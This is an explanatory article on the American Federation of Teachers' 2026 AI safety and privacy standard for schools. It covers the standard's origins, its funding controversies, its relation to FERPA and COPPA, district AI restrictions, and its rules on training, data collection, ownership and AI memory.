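# The American Federation of Teachers' AI safety and privacy standard for schools

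## What the standard is, who made it and which laws already applied

The AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools is a contract about the artificial intelligence products that companies sell to US schools. It restricts what a company may do with students' and teachers' data and what its AI may do in class. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), and Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft, signed it on 7 September 2026 and announced it in New York on 9 September. Microsoft was then the only company to have signed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed on 10 November with an agreement aligned with the standard (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*).

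The AFT has 1.8 million members, including schoolteachers, school support staff, university faculty, government employees and nurses. Its largest affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), has about 200,000 members in New York City. The UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, joined Weingarten and Smith at the announcement.

Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, presents the deal as one between the company and the AFT. Formally, the other party is the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), a training centre that the union launched in 2025 with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Weingarten signed for the Academy, using her title of AFT president. The Academy teaches at a UFT building in Manhattan and aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive, a news site for school administrators.

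The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a signed memorandum of agreement. Its 31 pages contain ten principles, a short set of general terms, and four addenda with technical requirements, notes on Microsoft's products and a checklist for the Academy. The term "provider" covers a company that signs, along with its affiliates and subcontractors. The principles apply to the provider's "educational products", meaning generative AI services that it designs and markets mainly for education and that people use through a login under a school's agreement.

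School districts are not parties to the memorandum. A district that wants the protections asks the provider to write them into the district's own agreement, and can then enforce them. Microsoft committed to offering this to every US district from 1 November 2026.

Reduced to a line each, the ten principles are:

1. Providers may not train AI models on student or educator data, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security.
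2. Providers may collect only the data that the product strictly needs.
3. The data belongs to the school customer and its students, and the customer controls how long the provider keeps it.
4. AI may not make decisions for teachers or students without meaningful human review or prior approval, and companion-style chatbots are off limits.
5. Providers must hold or pursue independent certifications, report data breaches within 72 hours and put violations right.
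6. Providers must protect the data with encryption, restricted access and yearly testing by outsiders.
7. Families must be able to get plain-language explanations of what the products do.
8. Products must be accessible, and providers must test how well they work for different groups of students.
9. Schools must get notice of significant new features, be able to switch them off, and be free to move to another provider.
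10. The bans on selling the data and on training with it continue after the contract ends.

### How a district buys AI software

A district that buys an AI product typically agrees to two sets of terms. The licence covers who may use the product, for how long and at what price. A separate data agreement governs what happens to personal data. Its name varies, and Microsoft calls its version a Data Protection Addendum.

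A district can put the standard's protections into the licence, the existing data agreement or an addendum. The wording may differ from the Academy's as long as the protections are at least as strong. Microsoft promises in its fact sheet that a district can do this without renegotiating or renewing its contract.

Much of a data agreement depends on a distinction from European data protection law. A *controller* decides why and how personal data is used, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. Suppose a middle school gives its seventh-graders an AI writing tool. The district decides that the tool will comment on essay drafts, that the drafts will stay on the system for one school year and that only the class teacher may read them. The district is the controller, and the company that stores the drafts and generates the comments is a processor. If the company then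 keeps some drafts to develop its own product, it is acting as a controller for that use because it has chosen a new purpose for the data.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* uses banking as a comparison. A customer who checks a balance online may be using a website that an outside firm runs on the bank's behalf.

In an addendum to the standard, Microsoft describes itself as a processor that handles personal data only on the customer's documented instructions. It defines those instructions broadly, to include its own data addendum and product terms as well as the way the customer configures and uses the service. Under that definition, a default setting that no administrator has touched could count as an instruction from the district. The processor role also shifts some duties to the school, as the rules on parental consent show.

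### FERPA: the law on school records

In its press release, the AFT referred to "the absence of any meaningful federal and state rules" for AI in schools. This is at least arguable for rules written specifically for AI. It is overstated for data, because two federal privacy laws already applied, and the standard requires providers to comply with both.

The older law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, or FERPA, which binds schools, districts and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education. *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), a Congressional Research Service legal briefing for Congress, describes two main requirements. Schools must let parents see their children's education records within 45 days of a request, and they may not release those records without the parents' written consent unless an exception applies. Both rights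 pass to the student at 18 or on entering college.

An education record must contain information directly related to a student, and the school, or someone acting for the school, must "maintain" it. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), parents objected to pupils marking each other's papers and calling out the scores. The Supreme Court found no violation, because nobody maintains such a grade before the teacher writes it in the gradebook. To the Court, the word "maintain" suggested keeping records in a filing cabinet in a records room or in a permanent secure database. It is arguable whether a pupil's half-finished conversation with an AI tutor qualifies, and the answer may depend on whether the system stores the conversation.

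Software companies usually receive school records through an exception for "school officials". The term sounds as if it meant employees, but it can cover contractors too. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* sets four conditions for them:

- The company performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
- The school has direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records.
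- The company uses personal information from the records only for the purpose for which the school disclosed it, and follows the limits on passing it on.
- The company fits the criteria for school officials that the school publishes in its yearly notice to parents.

Direct control is the hardest condition to meet. A school needs legal authority over what happens to the data, though not access to the company's server room. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), a digital rights group, pointed out that some vendors' standard terms undercut that authority. For example, some privacy policies allow the vendor to delete a school's content at any time without telling the school. A district that accepts such terms may no longer meet the condition for sharing the records.

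FERPA does not require a school to sign a written agreement with a vendor that it treats as a school official. Other exceptions, such as those for research studies and audits, do require one, as the department explained in an archived set of *Frequently Asked Questions*. A written contract is the obvious way to establish direct control, but the district and the company largely decide its terms.

A teacher can easily end up outside the exception, as a case from summer 2026 shows. Anthropic launched a programme called Claude for Teachers and pledged to align its student data protections with FERPA. In August, the company clarified that teachers who upload student work might still violate the law unless their district has also approved the programme (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*).

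The Department of Education enforces FERPA. Its Student Privacy Policy Office investigates complaints, and the department can withhold federal funds from a school that will not comply. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the school, even when the problem began with a vendor. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that parents and students cannot sue under FERPA. Walsh (2026) reported in *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* that federal officials increasingly cite student privacy laws in disputes with districts over gender identity. Those disputes concern what schools keep from parents and have little to do with what software companies do with data.

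### COPPA: the law on young children's online data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, binds companies directly. It covers websites and online services directed to children under 13, and others whose operators know they are collecting personal information from children of that age. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes and enforces the detailed rule.

Under that rule, a company must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses a young child's personal information. Parents can review what the company holds, have it deleted and stop further collection. The company must keep the data secure and may not require a child to give more information than is reasonably needed to take part.

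The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) revised these duties. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them, less than five months before Weingarten and Smith signed the standard. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and facial templates, and government-issued identifiers. Companies also need parental consent before they use children's data for targeted advertising or disclose it to third parties. The law firm Davis Polk described COPPA as an enforcement priority for the agency in 2026 (*FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*).

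Schools often consent to apps on parents' behalf, because asking every parent in a district to approve every app is slow. In 2024 the FTC proposed writing this practice into the rule, with conditions. The proposal would also have required schools and education technology companies to sign contracts giving schools control of the data, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals. The FTC dropped these provisions, which matter more for schools than the ones it kept, because the Department of Education was planning to change its own FERPA regulations and the FTC did not want the two sets of rules to conflict.

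The FTC continues to apply its earlier guidance. K-12 Dive reported that a district may still consent in place of parents if the company uses the data only for education and not commercially. The IAPP column calls the legal position ambiguous. The FTC was waiting for changes to FERPA. A July briefing from the law firm Nixon Peabody, *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026), listed a FERPA proposal for September 2026 that would cover disclosures to vendors and the definition of education records.

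In the meantime, contracts have to specify who asks for parental consent. Under the standard, a provider that acts as a controller must obtain any parental consent the law requires. If the provider is a processor, the district must obtain that consent or switch off the products concerned, and the provider must supply a way to record which children have consent. Microsoft describes itself as a processor, so the district is responsible for consent.

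### What a contract can reach

"HIPAA and FERPA never envisioned the advent of AI," Weingarten said at the announcement (HIPAA is the federal law on health information). The laws' age is part of the problem, but the two education-related laws also have limits unrelated to AI.

COPPA's protection ends at a child's thirteenth birthday, so it does not cover most high school students. FERPA has no such age limit, but it protects students' records, not employees'. Neither law therefore covers a teacher's lesson plans and prompts unless they contain information about a student. The standard covers educators, administrators and students of any age.

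The standard's definition of Student Data keeps FERPA's idea of information "directly related" to a student but drops the requirement that a school maintain it. The definition also explicitly includes prompts, AI outputs and metadata, which leaves little room to dispute whether it covers a student's unfinished conversation with an AI tutor. FERPA's regulations let schools release records without consent once they have removed everything that identifies a student, but a contract can restrict what a company does with that data afterwards.

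FERPA and COPPA are laws about information, and neither addresses questions about an AI's behaviour, such as whether a chatbot may simulate friendship with a twelve-year-old or whether an AI agent may submit a student's work for them. A company can agree by contract not to offer such features, or to leave them off until a school asks for them.

A district that has the standard's terms in its contract can also act on a breach without waiting for a federal agency. It can end the contract if the provider fails to fix a serious breach, and it can seek damages. The standard leaves all legal rights in place and adds to them where its own protections are stronger. State privacy laws and the model contracts that many districts already use address some of the same issues.

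A contract binds only those who sign it. A company that never joins owes schools no more than the law and its own terms require, and a district that never asks for the protections cannot enforce them itself. Weingarten called the agreement a first step and said at the announcement, "I want to have safeguards in law," as Gioino (2026) reported in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*.

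## From voluntary guidelines to a binding contract, 2024 to early September 2026

The AFT spent more than two years writing rules for AI in schools before any company signed them. It began in June 2024 with guidelines called the Commonsense Guardrails, which a task force of experienced educators organised around six values: safety and privacy, human interaction, educators' authority over teaching decisions, equity, democracy, and digital citizenship. The AFT launched them alongside more than $200,000 in grants for AI and technology projects in 11 districts. In Cincinnati, for example, teacher-led committees would draft AI policy for the union's contract with the district.

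The AFT published the second version, *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools*, in March 2025. It added a section on collective bargaining and three values: responsible and innovative use by students, responsibility shared with companies and lawmakers, and environmental sustainability.

Most of the advice is for schools:

- District technology staff should check software against privacy law before students use it, and keep checking afterwards.
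- Districts should agree a plan for data breaches with the local union and hold information sessions for parents.
- Teachers should choose the technology, and tell students before each assignment whether they may use AI fully, partly or not at all.
- Software may help to grade work, but a teacher should always make the final judgement about a student's performance.

The guidelines devote one paragraph to companies, and most of it is advice to schools. The AFT advised schools to work only with providers that prioritise safety, privacy and inclusivity, and said companies should be open about their tools and supply documentation, training and support. It offered no test for whether a provider did any of this, so a district following the advice still had to work out what to demand, such as how quickly a company must report a breach.

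No company signed the Guardrails, and the AFT had no power to impose them on a district. Collective bargaining was one way to give them legal force. The union suggested that its locals negotiate clauses on data policies, training and teachers' role in choosing software, though it described the bargaining section as "intended only as a guide". A labour contract binds the district and not its software suppliers, so it can require the district to consult teachers before buying a chatbot but cannot stop the chatbot's maker from training on what students type.

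In its July 2025 resolution *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, the AFT's executive council promised to pursue the Guardrails in local contracts and legislation. By May 2026, the teachers' union in St. Paul, Minnesota, had AI language in its labour contract. But in New York City, the UFT had no AI agreement with the school system when the Academy launched, as a writer for a New York educators' site complained in The Wire's *UFT’s $23m Sell‑Out* (2025).

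The same writer fairly described the core guidelines as "largely aspirational" and objected that they did not specify who would enforce them. The writer's complaint that the AFT had not pushed for state or federal oversight is weaker, at least against the 2025 version, in which the union said that regulators at both levels must mandate and fund privacy protections. In her foreword, however, Weingarten wrote that the federal administration had indicated it would not regulate AI, which left state and local governments as educators' only hope.

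### The Academy and its funders

The union's relationship with Microsoft predates the Guardrails. Weingarten first met Brad Smith in 2023 to discuss a partnership, according to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025). That December, the AFL-CIO, the labour federation to which the AFT belongs, announced its own partnership with the company. In August 2024, the AFT and Microsoft held a conference in Chicago for about 200 educators and school staff. Weingarten later approached OpenAI because she wanted an "agnostic" programme, in which a training session could use any company's tools.

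Weingarten, Mulgrew and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed an agreement to launch the Academy on 10 June 2025. The public announcement followed on 8 July, with a budget of $23 million over five years. CBS News, in *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI*, gave each company's share, as the AFT's spokesman described it:

| Company | Contribution | Period |
|---|---|---|
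| Microsoft | $12.5 million | Five years |
| OpenAI | $10 million | Five years |
| Anthropic | $500,000 | First year |

Those sums add up to the full $23 million. More than half came from Microsoft, which became the first company to sign the standard. OpenAI's share was $8 million in cash and $2 million in engineering support, computing access and technical guidance.

The target of 400,000 trained educators by 2030 is about one in ten US teachers. These educators would reach more than 7.2 million students, according to THE Journal's *New National Academy for AI Instruction to Provide Free AI Training*. The training is free to AFT members, starting with those in K-12 schools (kindergarten through high school).

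The companies could expect some commercial benefit from this. In *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025), OpenAI promised educators and course developers priority access to its technology and credits for building classroom tools with it. A teacher who learns to build lessons on one company's system may well keep using it, even if the course doesn't endorse any company.

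### Can the union police companies that fund it?

Some of the strongest opposition came from inside the AFT. On 17 September 2025 the representative bodies of the teachers' unions in Los Angeles and San Francisco passed resolutions against accepting the $23 million. CFT (2025), the AFT's California affiliate, followed on 4 October. Its state council said the money had created a "massive conflict of interest" that undermined members trying to keep untested AI tools out of their classrooms, or to stop employers from using them to manage or replace staff.

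CFT barred its staff and elected officers from taking payment from education technology companies or joining events those companies sponsored. It also required them to get approval from its executive council before helping with any AFT initiative that such a company subsidises. And it asked the AFT to disclose to members its legal and financial arrangements with the companies.

The Wire's writer raised the question of governance. The only publicly named board member was Roy Bahat, head of the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta, which the writer said invested in AI companies. It had not been announced whether privacy experts or parents would have seats. The writer wanted a binding agreement that included the school system as employer and covered data privacy, jobs and the right to refuse AI tools.

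The AFT answered its critics in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs*, calling the partnerships a "strategic necessity, not blind trust". It argued that AI was already changing schools, that the federal government did not want the union's views, and that a union that stayed away would have no influence over the products its members had to use. It accepted that many technology companies had not earned the public's trust, and said it was bringing in legal and technical experts to hold its partners to account. The academy adds on its website that the AFT keeps full control over content and messaging.

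Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had kept their promises not to influence the curriculum. Critics have not shown otherwise, but her assurance is not independent, because the union took the companies' money. The harder issue is whether the union can bargain freely with its funders.

The evidence for the union's argument that taking part brings results is mixed. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reported that Weingarten conceded the companies had been slower to sign up to the Academy's privacy and safety rules because they would have to change their products. This suggests that the union was asking for something that would cost them money. After ten months of partnership, none had signed. Microsoft eventually did, which supports the union's argument. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether a union without Microsoft's money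 would have obtained more or even got a meeting.

The Academy's role as the companies' counterparty in the standard is also difficult because its entire launch budget came from companies it would have to hold to their promises. The AFT recognised the same danger in May 2026, when Weingarten proposed a research consortium on AI and screens in schools and said that the industries whose products it studied should not pay for it. The Academy's own funding would not meet that condition. Her plan also called for federal teacher training independent of AI developers, Sparks reported.

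### Claude for Teachers and the "gold standard"

During the talks, the union called the text it was negotiating a "gold standard". Before any agreement was signed, Anthropic used the phrase to promote Claude for Teachers, which it launched on 14 July 2026. The product gives K-12 teachers in the US free access to premium features of Anthropic's AI assistant for a year. Teachers verify their employment with a school email address and a document such as a staff ID or pay stub.

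The product draws on the academic standards of all 50 states and has ready-made routines for planning lessons and adapting them to students at different levels. It also includes Claude Code and Cowork, agents that can carry out a series of steps without a prompt for each one. A teacher can schedule a daily review of "exit tickets", the short answers students hand in at the end of a lesson, and have the next day's plan adjusted to match. Students cannot use the product because Anthropic requires its users to be at least 18.

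In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised never to train its models on Claude for Teachers conversations and to cover student information with a K-12 data processing addendum that had "FERPA-aligned" protections. It also said it was working with the AFT to bring its terms and privacy practices into line with the gold standard. Weingarten called it important that Anthropic was "committing to these principles". But days later, at the AFT's convention, she said the union was still negotiating privacy protections with the companies, according to Sparks (2026), in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*. Anthropic did not sign an agreement until November.

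The examples in the announcement caused more trouble than the terms. Anthropic originally suggested that teachers could upload student rosters, test data and attendance records for Claude to analyse. Langreo (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers*, reported two objections from people who work on school data:

- Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's public schools, welcomed the competition but said that Anthropic had skipped over the district leaders who vet AI tools. Districts were trying to make teachers think twice before uploading data to an outside company.
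- Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, said that a company cannot simply declare itself compliant with FERPA. A district has to decide which of the law's exceptions applies, or whether parents must consent. Teachers can very rarely give that consent themselves.

Anthropic's education lead, Drew Bent, replied that teachers should always follow their district's policies and that a version for districts was on its way.

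Benjamin Riley, founder of the think tank Cognitive Resonance, was harsher. In Cognitive Resonance's *Why is Claude for Teachers?*, he pointed out that the product could meet FERPA's requirements only if teachers anonymised student data every time they entered it, and asked whether this was what Weingarten meant by a gold standard. He was judging the product against a standard that the parties had not finished, so his criticism has little bearing on the standard itself, but it is a fair criticism of Weingarten's decision to lend the union's name to the launch. Anonymising 30 exit tickets at the end of a school day is tedious, and a teacher who misses one name may have sent a student record to a company without permission.

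Anthropic amended the announcement twice. On 21 July it added a note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data in the product. On 28 August it replaced the examples of student data with de-identified classroom data and stated that using identifiable student information requires authorisation from the school or district. The same day, it launched a version for schools and districts through which they can give that authorisation.

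A company can keep its promise not to train on the data and still hold records that a teacher uploaded without the authority to share them. This is a practical argument for putting privacy terms in an agreement with the district, as the standard does, rather than in terms that each teacher accepts alone.

### Limits on students' own use

By then the AFT had also decided that contract terms were not enough for younger children. Weingarten proposed a ten-point plan with limits by age in *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (2026), a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 27 May. Students from prekindergarten to second grade, mostly aged eight or younger, would not use screens without a compelling reason, such as a disability. Elementary students would not use AI directly. Older students could use it only under an educator's supervision, and "social companion" chatbots, which simulate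 human relationships, would be off limits until at least age 16.

Weingarten said she was not calling for a ban on AI. Her evidence for the restrictions was mainly about screens. She cited the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, who found that fourth and eighth graders' national test scores were rising before states widely adopted digital technology and then began to decline. She acknowledged that correlation is not causation. Most of that technology also came before generative AI, so the scores provide little evidence of how chatbots affect children's learning.

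The speech was also politically awkward. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* (2026) noted that the day before it, the school district in Newark, New Jersey, publicised Weingarten's visit to elementary students using Khanmigo, an AI chatbot.

The seventh point of the plan was the gold standard, which Weingarten wanted to be a binding agreement between schools and any provider of AI services to teachers or students. She said companies that refused it should be barred from schools. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed "in principle", she said, but "it's not done until it's done". Another point was a tax on large technology companies. The AFT's spokesman told Chalkbeat that the union had not asked the companies about the tax. Delegates at the July convention voted to advocate for the tax and for the plan's limits on screens and student AI use.

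The two largest school districts in the country acted before the standard was ready. On 2 September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles both announced restrictions for the 2026–27 school year. They differ from Weingarten's proposal, and from each other:

| | Weingarten's proposal | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | No student-facing AI | No student-facing generative AI | Generative AI blocked on district devices and accounts |
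| Middle school | Only with an educator's supervision | No student-facing generative AI | Same block |
| High school | Only with an educator's supervision | AI literacy lessons, career courses and small pilots | Same block |
| Companion chatbots | Banned until at least 16 | Banned in all grades | No separate rule announced |

New York City's moratorium covers "grades 2K–8", according to New York City Public Schools' policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. 2-K is the city's programme for two-year-olds, and students usually finish eighth grade at 13 or 14. The moratorium reaches nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's public school students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). News reports differed on the grades covered. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) gave the range as pre-K to eighth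 grade, and Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026) gave it as kindergarten to eighth.

High school students in New York must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Up to 50,000 of them may join one of five pilots, most of which involve less than an hour of use a week. In one, students practise maths with a step-by-step AI coach for 20 minutes a week. The policy exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities, and students learning English keep access to the tools they need. Teachers may still plan lessons with approved AI tools, but they may not use AI to grade, monitor behaviour or make decisions about a student's placement or promotion. In April 2027, a coalition of teachers, parents, students and others will recommend what to do next.

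Los Angeles went further on age but relied on a filter. The district blocked generative AI on its laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 students, as Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after completing a lesson on digital citizenship. The announcement surprised even school board members on the district's new AI committee. The block also applies when students sign in to their district profile on a personal device, but they can still do homework with a chatbot on their own phone and account. AI features inside ordinary software are another problem, and Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, judged a ban very difficult to carry out technically.

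Both districts had restricted AI before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so soon afterwards, according to Tech Policy Press. By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a looser policy. The new restrictions may also be temporary, which is one reason to settle privacy terms before they are lifted.

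A week after the two districts' announcements, Weingarten and Smith presented the standard. It does not ban AI in classrooms or include Weingarten's proposed ban for elementary schools. Mulgrew supported both the standard and the city's restrictions, and said the union did not think AI was appropriate from kindergarten to eighth grade "at this point in time", Gioino reported. In New York, the standard's most immediate use would therefore be to protect teachers' data and any student information they enter. Few of the city's students stood to benefit directly that year, because none of the five high school pilots used a product from Microsoft, then the only company to have signed.

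## The September 2026 text: limits on collecting, using and keeping data

Four of the standard's ten principles (1, 2, 3 and 10) are mainly about data. They all depend on a few definitions, which determine how much protection a piece of data gets.

Suppose a seventh-grader types an essay about her parents' divorce into an AI writing tool. Her district licenses the tool as an educational product and has added the standard's terms to its contract. The AI suggests a clearer opening paragraph, and the company's servers log her account number, her device, the time and how long the reply took. A safety filter also raises an alert because one line of the essay suggests she might hurt herself. The company now holds her essay, the AI's reply, the log and the alert.

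### Which data the rules cover

The standard, as published by the National Academy for AI Instruction, defines Student Data as any information directly related to an identifiable student. Its examples include prompts, AI outputs, metadata, grades, disciplinary records, device identifiers, location data, recordings and "behavioral patterns". A provider that is unsure whether something is Student Data must assume that it is.

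Most of the bans apply to a wider category, Covered Data. This is Student Data plus anything that educators, administrators or the district own or generate when they use the product. A teacher's lesson plan is therefore Covered Data even if it mentions no student.

Covered Data does not include Telemetry Data, which is technical and operational data from running the product that nobody could reasonably link to an individual student or educator. A provider may associate Telemetry Data with a district, but only for security, reliability, debugging, capacity planning, monitoring and product improvement. The provider may not use it to train generative models, personalise a student's AI outputs, advertise, infer behaviour or build profiles of users.

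The student's data falls into these categories:

| Data | Category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | Student Data | It is a prompt from an identifiable student |
| AI's reply | Student Data | It is an output tied to her |
| Log with her account number | Student Data | It contains metadata and a device identifier |
| Log after proper de-identification | Telemetry Data | It is technical data that no longer points to her |
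| Self-harm alert | Student Data | It concerns her, though the safety exception allows some extra uses |

A company can thus move the log out of Covered Data by de-identifying it. It can't do the same with the essay about a divorce by deleting her name, because the definition of Telemetry Data covers only technical and operational data. The essay's length or the time the AI took to answer it could qualify. One loosely worded line in Principle 1 permits the use of de-identified data "for Telemetry Data", but that line refers back to the same definition.

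A smaller gap is that the standard bans training any AI model on Covered Data, but its ban on training with Telemetry Data mentions only generative models. A company could argue that it may train a non-generative model on de-identified logs to predict how many servers it needs, which seems harmless. A model that predicted which students were losing interest in their work would be more worrying, but the limits on profiling and behavioural inference should rule it out.

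### The training ban

Principle 1 forbids a provider from using Covered Data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". The company may not add the student's essay to a training set or use it to compare two versions of its chatbot, because that is benchmarking. It also may not train a smaller model on the reply, even though its own AI wrote it.

The ban still applies if the company removes her name, because it covers de-identified, aggregated and transformed versions of Covered Data. This makes it stricter than FERPA's rule on de-identified records. The company also can't use her essay as a source for synthetic data, which is artificial data made for training. For example, it could not have a model write a thousand essays resembling hers and then train on them. It could train on invented essays produced without Covered Data.

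The ban also covers data that the provider collected earlier. For example, a provider that holds essays from 2025 may not train on them now. But Principle 1 does not require it to withdraw or retrain a model already trained on them.

The same rule applies to subsidiaries, subprocessors and other partners, but not to an outside model that a user independently adds to the product. If a teacher connects another company's chatbot and sends it the essay, the district has to rely on that company's terms for protection.

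In its press release, the AFT said that technology companies "cannot use student data to train AI". That is accurate for general-purpose models, but it leaves out the safety exception. Microsoft's fact sheet mentions the exception in its summary of Principle 1 but not in its introductory paragraph on privacy.

### The safety exception

Principle 1 lets a provider process Covered Data to protect users or the security of the product, so a writing tool need not ignore a mention of self-harm. The other listed dangers include child sexual abuse material, grooming, threats of violence, bullying and unauthorised access to the system.

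The exception comes with these conditions:

- The processing must be reasonably necessary to detect, prevent, investigate or remedy the harm or threat.
- The provider may use the data only for that purpose. It may not use it for advertising, personalisation, user profiles, market research or unrelated products.
- It may process only the minimum amount of data that the purpose reasonably requires.
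- It may keep the data only as long as the safety purpose or the law requires. After that it must delete or de-identify it.
- It must maintain records that show what it processed, why and for how long, and make them reasonably available for audit.
- It may not use the data to improve a general-purpose or generative model, except to the limited extent that it is testing or improving a specific safety function.
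- In any dispute, the provider has to prove that it met the conditions, and the exception must be read narrowly.

The company may therefore scan the essay, raise an alert and keep the relevant passage while someone investigates. It may also use the passage to improve its self-harm filter. It may not use the alert to advertise a counselling app to her family or to change the tone of her future writing lessons.

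The AFT also said that student data would not be "repurposed". Using it to improve the filter is a new purpose, though most parents would probably find that easier to accept than advertising.

The boundary is clearest when the safety filter is a separate program, but the exception also lets a provider build the safety function into a broader model. If a chatbot itself recognises and responds to distress, improving that response may mean changing the model that also comments on essays. The wording permits this only for the specific safety function, and an outsider would probably be unable to check where that function ends.

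Each year, a senior officer of the provider must sign a statement to the Academy confirming that the company did not train on Covered Data outside the exception during the previous 12 months. The officer must also confirm that no data, "learnings, or model improvements" passed from the safety systems into any other model or product. A company with a separate filter could sign that with some confidence, but one whose chatbot does its own filtering would first have to explain what counts as the "safety system".

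The provider must supply the statement only "upon request", although the heading is "Annual Confirmation Required". The Academy's own checklist includes obtaining and reviewing the statement every year, so this discrepancy matters only if the Academy fails to ask. The same phrase makes less sense in the condition on records, because a company that starts keeping records only after a request may be unable to show what it did before.

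### What a provider may collect

Principle 2 limits collection, processing and storage to data that is "strictly necessary" for the specific product the district has bought. The writing tool needs the essay, and it may also need the student's class and teacher if the teacher is to see the draft. Principle 2 allows such details, along with the school, the device and a rough location, when the product requires them.

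A list of prohibited practices follows:

- precise or continuous tracking of location
- behavioural tracking, keystroke logging and continuous passive monitoring of attention
- long-term profiling of students or educators
- collection of biometric data, including face recognition, voice prints, gaze tracking and emotional inference
- collection of more data than the immediate session, administrative controls or oversight requires

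The heading above the list prohibits the items "without explicit written approval" from the school customer, so a district can permit any of them in writing. Location tracking has a further exception for a documented safety or operational need.

The AFT's claim that "students can never be tracked" is therefore wrong as a description of the contract. A district worried about AI-written homework might approve keystroke logging so that it can replay how a student typed her essay. There is also good reason not to make the ban absolute, since some students with severe motor disabilities control a computer with their eyes and a complete ban on gaze tracking would shut them out.

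The district gives the approval, and Principle 2 does not require it to ask parents or teachers first, apart from the parental consent the law already requires for young children. But the word "explicit" suggests that a default setting would not be enough, even under Microsoft's broad view of what counts as a customer's instruction. Microsoft describes the rule more carefully than the union does. Its fact sheet states that tracking, profiling and biometrics "require limits and review".

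Microsoft also negotiated an exemption for two of its products, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students practise public speaking. The list of prohibited practices does not apply to them, so Microsoft does not need a district's written approval. Under narrower limits set out in an addendum, the tools may process only the data needed for coaching, feedback or progress insights, and only during a speaking activity that the user has started. They may not process data for monitoring, profiling or other secondary purposes.

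A speaking coach has to analyse a voice, so some exemption makes sense, but this one lifts the whole list of prohibited practices, including location tracking and keystroke logging, which a speaking coach presumably does not need. The strict-necessity rule still applies, as does the training ban, which explicitly covers audio and biometrics. If the student read her essay aloud to Speaker Coach, Microsoft could analyse her delivery but could not train a speech model on the recording.

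Before a provider activates a major new feature or type of data collection, it must complete a privacy impact assessment, a review of the risks to the people whose data it handles. The requirement applies to changes likely to increase the risk to students, such as a new use for existing data or a significantly longer retention period. The provider follows its own standard procedure and shares the relevant documents on request, subject to confidentiality. A district therefore has to know that a new feature is coming and ask for the documents before it can see them.

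### Who owns the essay

Under Principle 3, all Covered Data belongs "exclusively to the EDU Customer and its students". The provider owns none of this data, including the AI's replies, and may not sell it or use it for advertising, research or product development. The provider may share the data only to provide the service, comply with the law or protect minors.

The AFT told educators, parents and students that data "remains theirs". The ownership clause does not name educators or parents, though Covered Data includes what teachers write. Read literally, the clause gives ownership of a teacher's lesson plan to the district and its students. It is probably meant to keep companies from claiming the data, not to settle what a teacher owns as an employee, but the omission is surprising in a contract that a teachers' union negotiated. The clause also does not explain how a district and a student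 share ownership of an essay, or who decides if the district wants to keep it and the student wants it deleted.

The provider must let the district export the district's data at any time in a standard format such as JSON, CSV or PDF. If the provider leaves out a category of data, it must identify the category and justify the omission. It may, for example, leave out short-lived security data and logs that it cannot associate with any user or account. The district should be able to take a student's essay and the AI's comments to another product, though perhaps not the full server log.

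The provider must keep Covered Data in North America or the European Union, and let the district find out which region its data is in. A district that wants its records to stay in the United States needs to add that requirement, because North America also includes Canada and Mexico.

### What the AI remembers

Some AI products save facts about a user for use in later conversations. The standard calls these Memory Files. They include preferences, profiles and summaries of past chats, and all count as Covered Data. In the example, the tool might save a note that the student's parents are divorcing and refer to it weeks later, when she asks for help with a story about a family.

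When a product keeps data about a student, she must be able to see in plain language what it has saved, erase the files and turn memory off without losing access to the tool. For younger students, a parent may do this through the district. The company may use a Memory File only to serve the user it concerns, and may never make one a condition of using the product.

The district can also disable memory or ask the provider to do so. Principle 2 says the district "must" disable any lasting memory that its retention rules or equivalent controls do not cover. This may have little legal force, because Principle 5 states that the standard imposes no obligation on the district. The Academy's checklist for its own products is firmer and tells staff to turn memory off unless approved deletion controls cover it.

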